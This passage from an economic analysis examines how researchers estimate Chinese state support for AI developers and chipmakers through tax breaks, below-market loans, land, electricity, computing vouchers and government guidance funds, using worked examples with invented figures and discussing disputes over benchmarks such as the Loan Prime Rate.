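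Zhipu, which develops large language models, had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). The IMF method calculates tax benefits from profit, so its estimate for Zhipu is zero, however many tax breaks the company qualifies for. The method omits breaks that a loss-making company can use, such as China's exemption from value-added tax for technology development services.

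The ratio of subsidies to revenue does not work for Zhipu either. Grants worth 10% of its revenue, the share the most heavily subsidised chipmakers receive, would come to 72 million yuan (about $10 million) and cover around 2% of its loss.

Larger studies mostly miss companies like Zhipu. The OECD database covers 15 industries, none of which is software. DiPippo and colleagues included software companies and found that they were among the most heavily subsidised relative to their profits, but the data covered only listed firms. Zhipu was the first of the "six AI tigers", a group of prominent Chinese AI start-ups, to go public, in January 2026. MiniMax listed the next day, and Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* names Moonshot AI, 01.AI, Baichuan Intelligence and Stepfun as the four that had not yet listed.

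Both start-ups are listed in Hong Kong, so they fall outside Zhu and Guo's sample of mainland listings. So do Alibaba and Tencent, which are among China's biggest spenders on AI. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, is not listed anywhere. Even when a large internet company reports a subsidy in its accounts, it rarely discloses how much supported AI and how much shopping or delivery.

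The state may give AI developers little cash in the first place. The columnist Robyn Mak argues that government funding is going to "hard tech" such as chips and aerospace, while unprofitable AI developers struggle to raise private capital. This fits the few available figures, but those come mostly from chip companies, whose accounts are easier to read.

Zhu and Guo's data put a rough limit on one part of the hidden money, cash grants to companies listed in mainland China. These companies reported 175.8 billion yuan in subsidies for 2025, and about a third went to what Zhu and Guo call the new economy, which includes electric vehicles, batteries and drugs as well as chips and computing. That is about 59 billion yuan ($8 billion), and only part of it can be for AI. The Renmin University forecast of AI spending by technology giants and telecoms operators that year was more than eight times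 the full 59 billion yuan. Counting these grants is therefore unlikely to change the comparison with the United States much.

The limit does not cover support that arrives as sales, and Beijing is relying more on such support. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes how the government now uses public procurement and state-owned enterprises to create demand for new technologies, with AI at the centre. The government is also cutting tax breaks and subsidies that it considers wasteful. A company that sells an AI system to a city government at a generous price records the whole payment as revenue, and its income statement does not show how much a private customer would have paid.

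## Cheap credit, land and power measured against a market price

The state can also support a company by charging it too little. A cheap loan, plot of land or electricity contract lowers the company's costs, but its accounts show only what it paid. Researchers estimate the support by comparing that price with the one a private seller would have charged:

support = (market price − price paid) × quantity

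For a loan, the price is the interest rate and the quantity is the amount owed. Companies rarely publish the rate on each loan, so researchers estimate an average rate by dividing the year's interest by the company's average debt. The market price is a benchmark rate, usually a base rate for very safe lending plus a spread, an extra charge for the risk that the borrower will not repay.

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker owes 10 billion yuan and pays 250 million yuan a year in interest, or 2.5%. If the market benchmark is 3.0%, its support is 0.5% of 10 billion, or 50 million yuan a year. If the benchmark is 4.5%, its support is 200 million. If the benchmark is 2.0%, the chipmaker is paying more than the market rate, so its support is zero. The debt and interest come from the accounts, but the benchmark is uncertain because no private lender made the loan.

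### How the OECD prices a loan

The best-known estimates of below-market borrowing come from the OECD's MAGIC database of large manufacturers. The OECD set out the approach in 2021 in *Measuring distortions in international markets*, a study of 306 firms in 13 industries. It divides the interest a company paid in a year by the average of its debt at the end of that year and the end of the year before. The OECD then builds a benchmark for the company from three parts:

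- The base rate depends on the currency of the debt and on local practice. For dollar debt, it is a rate at which banks and other financial firms borrow overnight. For yuan debt, it is the Loan Prime Rate (LPR).
- The credit-risk spread is the average gap between the yields on government bonds and on corporate bonds with the company's credit rating.
- The guarantee spread covers expected state help. Rating agencies first rate a company on its own performance, then raise the rating if they expect the government to rescue it. The OECD adds back the interest that the better rating saves.

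For the chipmaker, a base rate of 3.0%, a credit-risk spread of 0.9 points and a guarantee spread of 0.6 points would give the 4.5% benchmark. The guarantee spread accounts for 60 million of the 200 million yuan in support. The OECD counts this amount even though no official has paid it and the bank may have been right to expect a state rescue, because a competitor without state backing would have to pay more for the same loan.

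Dividing interest by average debt can show a subsidy where there is none. Suppose an AI company with no debt borrows 10 billion yuan at the start of December, at a market rate of 3%. It pays 25 million yuan in interest that year, and the average of its opening and closing debt is 5 billion, so its apparent rate is 0.5%. Against a 3% benchmark, the formula gives 125 million yuan of support, although the loan was not subsidized. The formula understates support when a company repays debt late in the year. These errors mostly cancel out across hundreds of mature manufacturers, but they would not in a sample of AI companies that were all borrowing more each year.

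The same method detects American support. Over 2005–2024, the OECD found relatively large below-market borrowing at North American companies, almost all of it from US Treasury loans to Michigan carmakers during the financial crisis.

### The dispute over the Loan Prime Rate

Cheap loans make up two-thirds of the support that the OECD finds at Chinese companies, so its estimate depends heavily on the choice of base rate. Yuankun Li (2026) argues in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* that the OECD chose one that inflates the result. Li works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution.

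Li objects that the OECD compares unlike rates. For Western companies, the base rate is close to what banks pay for their own funds, whereas the LPR is a reference rate for what banks charge their customers, so it already includes the bank's margin. Li tested the effect on companies listed in mainland China from 2019 to 2024, in roughly the industries that the OECD covers, changing only the base rate. For the 147 largest firms, estimated below-market borrowing was 16.68 times as large with the LPR as with the yield on Chinese government bonds, and 5.65 times as large as with SHIBOR, the rate at which banks in Shanghai lend to one another. The LPR gave the higher estimate in every industry.

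Li also points to central bank data for March 2026, when the one-year LPR was 3.0%. Banks made 48.81% of new loans below the LPR, 9.31% at it and 41.88% above it. If every loan below the LPR counts as support, almost half of all new lending in China is subsidised. Like Li, Zhu and Guo conclude from these figures that the LPR works as an average rate, not the best rate available. They add that Chinese mortgage rates have been below the five-year LPR since 2023. By the OECD's reasoning, this would mean that China is heavily subsidising home buyers, but weaker demand for homes is a simpler explanation.

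The OECD favors the loan prime rate (LPR) partly because it chooses base rates according to what is available and what each country's lenders use, and Chinese banks price their loans from the LPR. The OECD also notes that state banks and policy banks, which lend to carry out government policy, make most corporate loans in China. This weakens the case for both the LPR and its alternatives. Boullenois and colleagues consider Chinese market rates too distorted by state lending to be reliable benchmarks. In its case against Chinese electric vehicles, the European Commission used an international charge for credit risk instead.

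Each benchmark assumes something different about the borrower. The rates below are invented, and the example is again the chipmaker that owes 10 billion yuan at 2.5%.

| Benchmark | Rate | What it assumes | Support (million yuan a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond yield | 2.0% | The company is as safe as the state | 0 |
| LPR | 3.0% | The company is an ordinary good customer of a bank | 50 |
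| Government bond yield plus spreads | 3.5% | The company carries its own risk, with no state guarantee | 100 |
| LPR plus spreads | 4.5% | The same, and the LPR itself includes no charge for risk | 200 |

Li's ratios are so large partly because the simplified formula appears to leave out the spreads. A government bond yield alone is a poor benchmark for a company, since no private lender would consider a chipmaker as safe as the state. Very few companies borrow more cheaply than their government, so support measured this way is close to zero, and almost any other estimate is many times larger. With spreads added to both base rates, the ratio in the example is only two to one. Li accepts that the OECD's full estimate would not fall by the same multiples.

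The table also suggests a more precise version of Li's objection. The OECD measures credit risk as the gap between corporate and government bond yields, so the natural base to add it to is a government bond yield. The LPR already includes some compensation for the risk of lending to a company, so adding the whole spread to it counts part of that risk twice. But if the spreads come from Chinese bonds, they are probably too narrow, because investors expect the state to rescue many of the companies that issue them. The first error makes the benchmark rate too high and the second makes it too low, and the OECD does not publish the company-level data that would show which is larger.

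The OECD's total for Chinese companies was 2.4% of revenue, including 1.6 percentage points for loans. As a rough calculation, dividing the loan part by Li's 16.68 would lower the total to about 0.9%, and halving the loan part, as in the example, would lower it to 1.6%. The OECD's figure is therefore probably too high, but Li's test does not show that the true figure is near 0.9%.

The two sides also interpret the same lending data differently. Rhodium Group's *The Banks Behind the China Shock* reports that banks made 58% of new loans at or below the LPR in December 2025, almost exactly the same share as in March 2026. Rhodium Group treats this as evidence that below-market lending is spreading. Few private companies want to borrow, but officials still press banks to lend more, so the banks cut their rates and turn to state-owned enterprises. Weak demand would lower interest rates in any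 country, which supports Li and Zhu and Guo. But banks without lending targets would probably respond by lending less as well as charging less. The share of loans at or below the LPR cannot separate the effect of weak demand from that of official pressure.

### Comparing Chinese companies with one another

Comparing borrowers inside China can avoid the need to choose a benchmark. Using a regression in their IMF study of listed firms, Garcia-Macia and colleagues found that manufacturers pay interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than other companies with similar profitability, growth prospects and risk. They value this discount at 0.4% of GDP.

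For the chipmaker with 10 billion yuan of debt, a 0.4-point discount would be worth 40 million yuan a year, a little less than the estimate from the LPR alone. Nationally, a 0.4-point discount is worth 0.4% of GDP only if it applies to debt about as large as GDP, which is a lot for manufacturers to owe. The national figure probably depends heavily on the same extrapolation from listed to unlisted companies that is behind the IMF estimate of total support.

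The regression cannot detect a subsidy that every company receives. If state banks undercharged all companies in China by one percentage point, the gap between manufacturers and other companies would not change. The regression can also overstate a subsidy if banks overcharge the comparison group. Controlling for risk reduces that problem. According to Rhodium Group, the median listed manufacturer paid 0.85 percentage points less than the median listed company outside manufacturing in 2025. That is about twice the gap the IMF researchers found after adjusting for differences between firms.

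For AI, the larger difficulty is that the IMF researchers looked for cheap credit only in manufacturing. Chipmakers are manufacturers, but companies that develop language models are not, so the developers' loans are counted in the unsubsidised benchmark. If banks have begun to favour AI developers, cheap loans to them would lower that benchmark and slightly reduce the measured support for chipmakers.

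### When no private lender would lend

Rhodium Group argues that the amount a company can borrow, as well as the interest rate, can act as a subsidy. A company that can always borrow more does not have to become profitable, and it can expand when its competitors would have to close. For the weakest borrowers, getting a loan at all can matter more than the interest rate.

Rhodium Group gives the example of Chengxing, a chemical company that obtained a credit facility of up to 500 million yuan at 3% after losing money for three years in a row. That rate equals the one-year loan prime rate (LPR), so measured against the LPR alone, Chengxing received no support. If a private lender would have charged 8%, the company saved up to 25 million yuan a year. If no private lender would have taken the risk, there is no market rate to compare with, and the value of the support is closer to the bank's expected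 loss. With a 30% chance that the company repays nothing, that loss would be 150 million yuan on a fully drawn facility.

A borrower's own bonds sometimes provide a benchmark for its loans. In December 2022, banks gave Zunyi Daoqiao, a company through which a local government in Guizhou borrows, 20 more years to repay 15.6 billion yuan of loans. They also cut the interest rate to as little as 3%, while investors were demanding more than twice that on the company's bonds. If all the loans carried the 3% rate, the company saved more than 468 million yuan a year compared with paying the bond rate. This estimate may be too low, since few bond investors would have agreed to wait another 20 years.

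Some evidence suggests that political pressure leads Chinese banks to make worse loans. Rhodium Group cites a study of 300,000 loans from a large state bank whose branch managers had monthly targets. The managers lent 92% more than usual at the end of each month. Loans made to state-owned enterprises at those times defaulted at about three times the rate of comparable loans to other companies.

Boullenois and colleagues found that bank loans to listed semiconductor companies tripled between 2018 and 2023, the largest increase in any manufacturing industry. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because US export controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers at home. An estimate of interest savings would not show how much of this lending private banks would have refused.

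### Loans to AI companies

China's six largest state-owned banks had almost 23 trillion yuan ($3.23 trillion) of technology loans outstanding at the end of June 2025, according to *Large lenders go all in on tech finance* (Jiang, 2025). Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms stood at 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, up 19.8% in a year, according to *Chinese banks boost loans to tech sector as Beijing ramps up* (The Standard). But the central bank reported 3.27 trillion yuan a year earlier, which would imply growth of only 11%. It may have changed which firms it counts.

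The subsidy in these balances is only the interest saved. The table applies two discounts to each balance: the 0.4 percentage points from the IMF regression, and the 2 percentage points by which the invented chipmaker's rate was below a benchmark with full risk spreads.

| Lending | Amount owed (yuan) | Support a year at 0.4 points | Support a year at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology loans, six largest state banks | 23 trillion | 92 billion | 460 billion |
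| Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms | 3.63 trillion | 14.5 billion | 72.6 billion |
| One loan to a small AI company | 5 million | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The first two balances overlap, since the large state banks also lend to small firms. Neither has a published AI share. If 5% of the big banks' technology loans, or 1.15 trillion yuan, went to AI, the support would be 4.6 billion yuan a year at the lower discount and 23 billion at the higher one.

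The central bank also lends cheaply to banks. Rhodium Group describes a 500 billion yuan facility, launched in 2024, that lends to them for one year at 1.75% to support technology and equipment upgrades. If the banks would otherwise have paid 2%, the facility saves them 1.25 billion yuan a year when fully used. Technology companies benefit only if the banks pass the saving on, and in that case it already shows up in the companies' own interest rates, so adding the banks' saving to the companies' would count it twice.

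Banks have recently started to lend against a company's use of AI, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Token use gives a rough idea of how much business a company does. Yicai's *Guangdong Launches ‘Token Loan’ to Finance China’s Booming Computing-Power Sector* describes a product that helps computing companies get credit based on how many tokens they produce and use and on the value of their service contracts. The Next Web's *Chinese banks and carriers have turned AI tokens into rewards, monthly plans* (2026) reports a similar plan in a district of Guangzhou.

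Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China now offer such loans too, typically worth several million yuan per borrower, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). Caixin gives no interest rate, so the size of any discount is unknown. If a thousand companies each borrowed 5 million yuan at a discount of 2 percentage points, they would owe 5 billion yuan in total and save 100 million yuan a year, or about $15 million. They would save less if they didn't use their whole credit line, because they pay interest only on what they draw.

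These loans probably help young AI companies more by giving them access to credit than by lowering its price. The companies own little that a bank can seize, and token records give banks another way to judge them. Lending on this basis could be a sensible commercial innovation or a way to meet a lending target. The Standard reports that one lender in Jiangsu aims to increase its new loans to high-tech companies by 30% in 2026, and that analysts warn the lack of collateral could lead to losses. Losses on these loans will be better evidence of a subsidy than their interest rates, but they will take several years to appear.

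Interest savings also look small beside the cost of the AI build-out. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts Chinese AI capex of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. If companies borrowed all of it at 2 points below the market rate, they would save 18.6 billion yuan in the first year, or 2% of the capex. If they repaid nothing for five years, the savings would add up to 10%. Both figures are too high, because the largest Chinese technology companies also pay from their own cash flow, as Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026) notes. State banks contribute much more when they lend to companies that private banks would have refused, but the capex total already includes the chips and buildings those loans paid for.

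The dispute over the LPR matters less for AI than for steel or shipbuilding. The OECD finds that below-market borrowing is small in technology industries, since companies there raise more of their money by selling shares. Zhu and Guo report a similar pattern in China. From 2019 to 2025, listed companies in their "new economy" group that own few physical assets raised 2.0 trillion yuan in equity and 640 billion in new debt. If the state is supporting AI companies on a large scale through finance, it is more likely to do so by accepting poor returns on its shares, a form of support that the MAGIC database does not yet measure.

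### Land

Local governments in China control the supply of urban land and sell companies the right to use it for a fixed period. Data on individual sales are public, so the prices companies pay are easier to find than the interest rates on their loans. The hard part is again estimating what the land would have cost without state support.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues used the land registry to compare industrial plots with land sold for other uses within one kilometre, and found that the industrial plots sold at a discount of at least two-thirds. Comparing neighbouring plots matters because factories tend to be on the edges of cities, where all land is cheaper. Boullenois and colleagues cite research that found residential land sold for about ten times as much as industrial land across China in 2019, a discount of about 90%, though some of that larger gap reflects location.

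Suppose a data-centre operator buys a 50-year right to 100,000 square metres of industrial land at 1,000 yuan per square metre, while land nearby sells for 3,000. The discount gives the operator 200 million yuan of support once, which averages 4 million yuan a year over the 50 years. If the data centre costs 10 billion yuan to build and equip, the discount equals 2% of that cost.

Comparing industrial land with neighbouring residential plots probably overstates the subsidy. Residential rights last 70 years, against 50 for industrial land, and a developer can sell apartments for far more than a factory owner can earn from the same ground. An industrial buyer is not allowed to build homes, so it would never pay the residential price. A factory also pays local taxes for decades, which could make a low price a good deal for the city. But the city can also widen the gap itself by releasing little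 land for housing, which raises the residential price.

Other benchmarks give different results. In the electric-vehicle case, the European Commission compared Chinese land prices with prices in Taiwan. Boullenois and colleagues report that CSIS estimated land subsidies at 206 billion yuan, or 0.21% of GDP, in 2019. The IMF paper's figures imply about 0.5% of GDP in 2023. Earlier IMF work found that land subsidies had been falling as a share of GDP, so the higher later figure probably reflects a difference in method. Neither estimate measures how much land went to AI companies, which need little of it compared with carmakers or steel mills.

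### Electricity

Electricity is a bigger cost for AI because data centres use so much of it. Boullenois and colleagues report that several Chinese cities and provinces, including Guizhou, Henan and Inner Mongolia, have offered data centres cheap power since 2015. The centres pay 0.35 yuan or less per kilowatt-hour, while the ordinary industrial price is 0.6–0.8 yuan.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At a discount of 0.25–0.45 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it saves 219–394 million yuan a year ($30–55 million). Ten gigawatts of data centres at the same discount would save 22–39 billion yuan a year, or 2–4% of the capex Rhodium Group expects in 2026.

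This probably overestimates the saving in these places. The ordinary price is a national range, and regions such as Inner Mongolia have cheap coal and wind power nearby. If a private supplier there would have charged 0.45 yuan, the saving for the 100-megawatt centre falls to 88 million yuan. The published discounts are also old, and the power terms in newer contracts may differ. Payments from more recent local schemes that cover part of an AI data centre's electricity bill would add to the total, unless the low price already includes them.

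China's energy subsidies for industry are roughly in line with the OECD average and well below those in Russia and some Middle Eastern countries, according to Boullenois and colleagues. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* study of energy estimated support through below-market energy at $63–155 billion over 2010–2020, mainly in natural gas and electricity, with more in the Gulf states than in the other economies it covered. A Gulf government can therefore support a data centre heavily without making any payment to it. The size of that support depends on the benchmark. A gas price that covers the producer's costs may contain no subsidy by that measure, but a large one if the producer could earn far more by exporting the same gas.

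### Computing vouchers

Vouchers for computing power are the easiest cheap input to value because the customer and the city both know the full price. If a small company rents 1 million yuan of computing and a voucher covers 80%, the company pays 200,000 yuan and receives 800,000 in support. The schemes in Shanghai, Chengdu and Shandong described earlier have announced budgets totalling 830 million yuan, which is the most they can pay unless the governments add money.

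Some of the benefit may go to the computing provider. If the provider raises its price from 1 million to 1.2 million yuan because customers have vouchers, the city pays 960,000 yuan and the customer pays 240,000. The customer is 760,000 yuan better off than without the scheme, and the provider gains the other 200,000 yuan of the city's payment. In China the provider may be a state-owned telecoms operator, in which case part of the voucher money returns to the state.

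Vouchers are also easy to count more than once. A city may pay for them from its science budget, so they may already be in the government spending total, and the provider records the money as ordinary revenue. In that case, an estimator who adds together the voucher budget, local science spending and the provider's sales counts the same yuan three times.

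## Government guidance funds and state shareholdings

The state can also finance a company by buying part of it, and in China it often does this through guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts budget money into a fund and seeks the rest from other investors. Officials call the other investors' money "social capital", and most funds aim to raise 70–80% of their total from it, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). A manager, the general partner, chooses the investments. The investors who supply the money, the limited partners, take the gains and losses.

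Social capital often comes from the state too. The first phase of China's national chip fund had no private investors. The finance ministry held 25.95%, the investment arm of the China Development Bank 23.07% and the state tobacco company 14.42%.

### Why fund sizes do not add up

Some guidance funds buy shares in companies directly, and some invest in other funds. According to ChinaTalk, the national venture fund that China launched in 2025 has three tiers. The national fund finances regional funds, which finance sub-funds that private venture firms typically run.

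The table shows an invented chain of this kind, in billions of yuan. A central fund of 10 puts all its money into a regional fund of 30, which puts all its money into a sub-fund of 90.

| Fund | Money from the fund above | New money | Registered size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central fund | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Regional fund | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sub-fund | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 40 | 90 | 130 |

The registered sizes add up to 130 billion yuan, but this counts 40 billion twice as it moves down the chain of funds. At most 90 billion can reach companies, and slightly less after management fees.

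In this chain, the central government could report that its 10 billion yuan had mobilised another 80 billion. If provinces and state-owned enterprises supplied all of the regional fund's new money and half of the sub-fund's, the state would have provided 60 billion of the 90 billion, and private investors only 30 billion. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission makes a similar claim for one city fund. It says the 2.855 billion yuan that the fund approved for 23 sub-funds brought in more than 19 billion, but it does not separate private money from state money. Local government bonds financed the same fund's growth from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan. An analyst who added the city's borrowing to the size of the fund would count that 5 billion twice.

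### From targets to invested money

Most totals for guidance funds come from Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks venture capital. At the end of 2024 it counted 2,178 funds with 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital, according to ChinaTalk. Excluding public-private partnerships that build infrastructure, 2,023 funds had 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion) in commitments, or 62% of their combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan.

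Even the 6.44 trillion is the registered capital of the funds' legal entities, not cash. It may also count some money twice, because guidance funds sometimes invest in other guidance funds.

Nobody seems to publish a total for paid-in capital. The nearest substitute is the size of the portfolios that the funds manage. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (杨, 2025) reports that He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, put this at about 4.5 trillion yuan for more than 2,000 government funds in June 2024. That is 70% of the capital committed by the end of that year. The measure is imperfect because a portfolio also shrinks when a fund sells its shares and returns the money.

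The amount of capital invested is even harder to establish. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, examined 1,849 funds in Zero2IPO's database. By 2021, only 26% had reached their target size and 34% had made a recorded investment. The city of Guiyang, for example, helped set up a big-data fund in 2016, hoping to attract 100–150 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had promoted the industry left for another post a year later, and the database showed no investment by the fund in 2021.

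National auditors found a much smaller share of idle funds in 2018, when only six of the 36 provincial venture funds they checked had never invested. Their sample was small and covered only one type of fund, but Zero2IPO relies on public deal records and will miss some investments. The share of idle funds was therefore probably well below two-thirds. The share of idle money was probably lower still, because national funds are several times larger than local ones and the best known have invested heavily.

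### Tracing state money to AI companies

The $184 billion estimate of state funding for Chinese AI companies comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). They compiled a list of 1,863 government funds from Zero2IPO and CVSource, another deals database. They then looked up the funds in Tianyancha, a commercial copy of China's company registry that lists the current and past shareholders of every registered firm.

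Researchers used the registry to trace government money through chains of funds, each owning part of the next, until they reached a company that made goods or sold services, up to four layers down. They had to do this because 73% of the money went through intermediate funds. They linked more than 90% of the total to 45,419 companies.

Counting money where the chain ends avoids adding up fund sizes, but it leaves the question of how much of that money to count as government investment. In the invented chain, the central government supplied one-ninth of the sub-fund, so if the sub-fund buys 9 million yuan of shares in an AI company, 1 million of that is central money. The paper does not explain whether it would count 1 million or all 9 million as government investment. If it counts the full amount, the $184 billion includes private money invested through the same funds.

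To identify AI companies, Beraja and colleagues searched the business descriptions of about 80 million registered firms for keywords. The list included "deep learning" and "facial recognition", but also "big data", "automation" and "image processing". About 1.4 million firms matched, and government funds had invested in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023.

This definition is very broad. China's industry ministry counted just over 6,600 AI companies nationwide in June 2026, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). State funds cannot have backed more AI companies than existed, so the study must include many firms that the ministry would put in other industries, such as makers of factory equipment. Colvin and colleagues read the descriptions of research projects that a keyword search had labelled AI, and their estimate of AI money fell by almost four-fifths. A similar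 cut here would reduce $184 billion to less than $40 billion. Company registrations are different from research projects, so the right reduction could be much smaller, but any comparison that uses a narrower definition of AI needs some reduction.

### Why $184 billion and not $210 billion

Beraja and colleagues also report that the government funds had $912 billion in total and that AI companies received 23% of the funds' investment. Multiplying the two gives about $210 billion, which seems to contradict the $184 billion. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, applies the 23% to the $912 billion.

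The two figures measure different things. The paper's introduction describes the $912 billion as money invested over a decade, but its data section describes it as the funds' total capital. The second description fits the other evidence better, because it is close to the $940 billion that Zero2IPO counted as raised by all guidance funds by 2022. If $184 billion was 23% of the money invested, total investment was about $800 billion. The remaining $112 billion would be capital that the funds had not yet invested or that the researchers could not trace to a company.

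The $184 billion is therefore the better figure for state investment in AI companies, because it sums the transactions the researchers identified. It still depends on the broad definition of AI and how they counted mixed funds.

### Growth and private investors

Beraja and colleagues also compared how AI companies performed after receiving government or private money, measuring output by the number of software products. Government funds chose weaker companies; before the investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software. By the end of 2023, output had grown by around 500% at government-backed firms and around 400% at privately backed ones.

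Part of this difference comes from the government-backed firms' lower starting point. A company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500%, while one that goes from three to 15 has grown by 400% and added more than twice as many products. The privately backed firms finished with more software in total. The comparison also cannot show that government money caused the growth, because the funds may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway.

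Of the 9,623 AI companies with government money, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and in about 71% of these cases the government invested first. A private investor was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when a local government's fund had bought shares directly than when another region's fund had invested through an intermediary. The difference was 23 points for companies with little software to show and 14 points for companies with more.

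Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a signal. Private investors seem to learn something from the government's choice of a company, such as whether it suits future policy. Officials may also invest directly only in companies that already look promising, or private investors may expect a state-backed company to get contracts and permits more easily. The explanation makes little difference to an estimate of total investment. Private money that followed the state is already in the private total, so multiplying state investment by a leverage ratio and then adding the private figure would count that money twice.

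### The national funds

The funds that get the most attention abroad belong to the central government.

| Fund | Launched | Size (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 |
| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 |
| National venture guidance fund | 2025 | 100 |

The funds' sizes add up to 847 billion yuan, but this counts some money twice, because part of the AI fund came out of the third phase of the chip fund. The true total is between 787 and 847 billion yuan. The three phases of the chip fund alone come to nearly $100 billion. Very little of that is AI investment in a narrow sense, since the fund has financed chip factories, memory makers and equipment suppliers whose products also go into phones and cars. But China could not make its own AI chips without some of those companies, so an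 estimator has to choose what share of the chip fund to count as AI investment.

The venture guidance fund has the same structure as the invented chain. Its three regional funds have registered capital of roughly 30–47 billion yuan each, so together they are about as large as the national fund that helped to finance them. Adding the two levels would give more than 200 billion yuan, but would count the national fund's contributions to the regional funds twice. The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals, which cover quantum technology, drugs and chips as well as AI.

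The AI fund has disclosed three direct investments, all in developers of large models. Caixin reports that it put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan, so the fund's stake is about 0.28%. The fund also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the Chinese business of Kling, the video generator owned by the internet company Kuaishou. The third investment was in Moonshot AI, in a round that valued the company at $35 billion, but Caixin does not report how much the fund invested.

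The two known amounts total 2.38 billion yuan (about $350 million), or 4% of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan. The fund may also have put money into sub-funds and undisclosed deals. The rest could take years to spend, since guidance funds usually last 10–20 years, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Spread over ten years, the whole fund would come to 6 billion yuan a year, less than the roughly 20 billion that a single large technology company can spend on AI in a few months.

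The DeepSeek stake makes the state a shareholder in the company for very little money. The stake may matter because it gives the state influence over the company, which no estimate of investment measures.

### The state's share of venture capital

Besides guidance funds, state-owned enterprises and banks also supply money to privately managed funds. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds contributed 41% of the capital that limited partners put into Chinese private-equity and venture funds in 2023, up from 30% in 2020. With state-owned enterprises included, the 2023 share was 78%.

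State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Both figures come from Zerone, a Chinese data provider.

The state's share of fund commitments can rise while the amount it commits falls. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reports that institutional investors committed 1.27 trillion yuan to funds in 2024, about 60% of the 2020 level, and that 1.13 trillion of this came from the state. If the total fell at an even pace, it was about 1.9 trillion in 2021, and the state's 79% share was about 1.5 trillion. State commitments would then have fallen by roughly a quarter by 2024, while the state's share grew because private commitments fell faster. Within the state's total, guidance fund commitments still grew, rising 44%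 in 2024 to 229.9 billion yuan.

That yearly figure allows a rough check on the $184 billion, which averages $7.7 billion a year. If 23% of the guidance funds' 2024 commitments went to AI, the amount would be about 53 billion yuan, or $7.3 billion. The two annual figures are fairly close, but both use the same broad definition of AI, and the 2024 figure counts money promised to funds, some of which will reach companies years later or not at all.

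These shares also suggest that some AI investment counted as private is state-financed. When a private venture firm invests from a fund financed by state-owned enterprises, a deals database is likely to record the firm's name and classify the deal as private.

### When a share works like a loan

Many Chinese investors buy shares with a redemption clause, which obliges the company to repurchase the shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as going public by a certain date. ChinaTalk reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include such a clause, and that in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Rhodium Group finds that state investors are more likely than others to insist on such protection, because officials fear that a loss will look like corruption.

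Suppose a state fund pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of an AI company, which must buy the shares back at 8% interest a year if it has not listed within five years. If the company lists at a high price, the fund sells its shares and keeps the profit, as an equity investor would. If it does not list in time, it owes the fund 147 million yuan, much as if it had taken out a loan.

Buyback clauses can inflate the estimates because a company may repay an early investor with money from a later one. If a company raises 100 million yuan from a guidance fund, then raises 300 million in a new round and uses 147 million of it to buy back the fund's shares, only 153 million of the new money is left for chips and salaries. The two rounds add up to 400 million yuan of investment, but the company has had only 253 million to spend.

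The clauses also hide borrowing from loan-pricing methods, which are based on interest payments and bank debt. Luong and colleagues describe funds that used "debt disguised as equity", and others that lent money openly. A fund in the city of Weifang gave a maker of car transmissions 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt. In a database that records only the fund's total investment, all 113.2 million would appear as a shareholding.

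### How much of a stake is a subsidy

The subsidy in a state shareholding depends on the return that the state accepts and the return that a private investor would require:

subsidy = amount paid − expected payout ÷ (1 + market return)^years

Suppose a guidance fund pays 100 million yuan for shares that it expects to sell in five years, and accepts an expected return of 5% a year. The expected payout is 127.6 million yuan. A private investor who wants 15% a year would pay 63.5 million for the same shares, so the subsidy is 36.5 million. The subsidy is 20.8 million if private investors want 10%, and 48.7 million if they want 20%.

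State investment averaged $7.7 billion a year, so the same percentages give an annual subsidy of about $1.6–3.8 billion. The returns are hypothetical, so this range shows only how much the subsidy can differ from the cash invested. A fund with a redemption clause would be near the low end, since it expects to recover more when a company does badly.

Some evidence suggests that the state accepts low returns. Luong and colleagues found that sponsors of guidance funds sometimes give up their own returns or absorb other investors' losses to attract social capital. In 2020 the city of Qingdao lowered the return it required from its funds. But much of the benefit of these concessions goes to the other investors, and it helps an AI company only if they pay more for its shares. A state investor may also accept a low return because it has chosen a safe company, as a private investor would.

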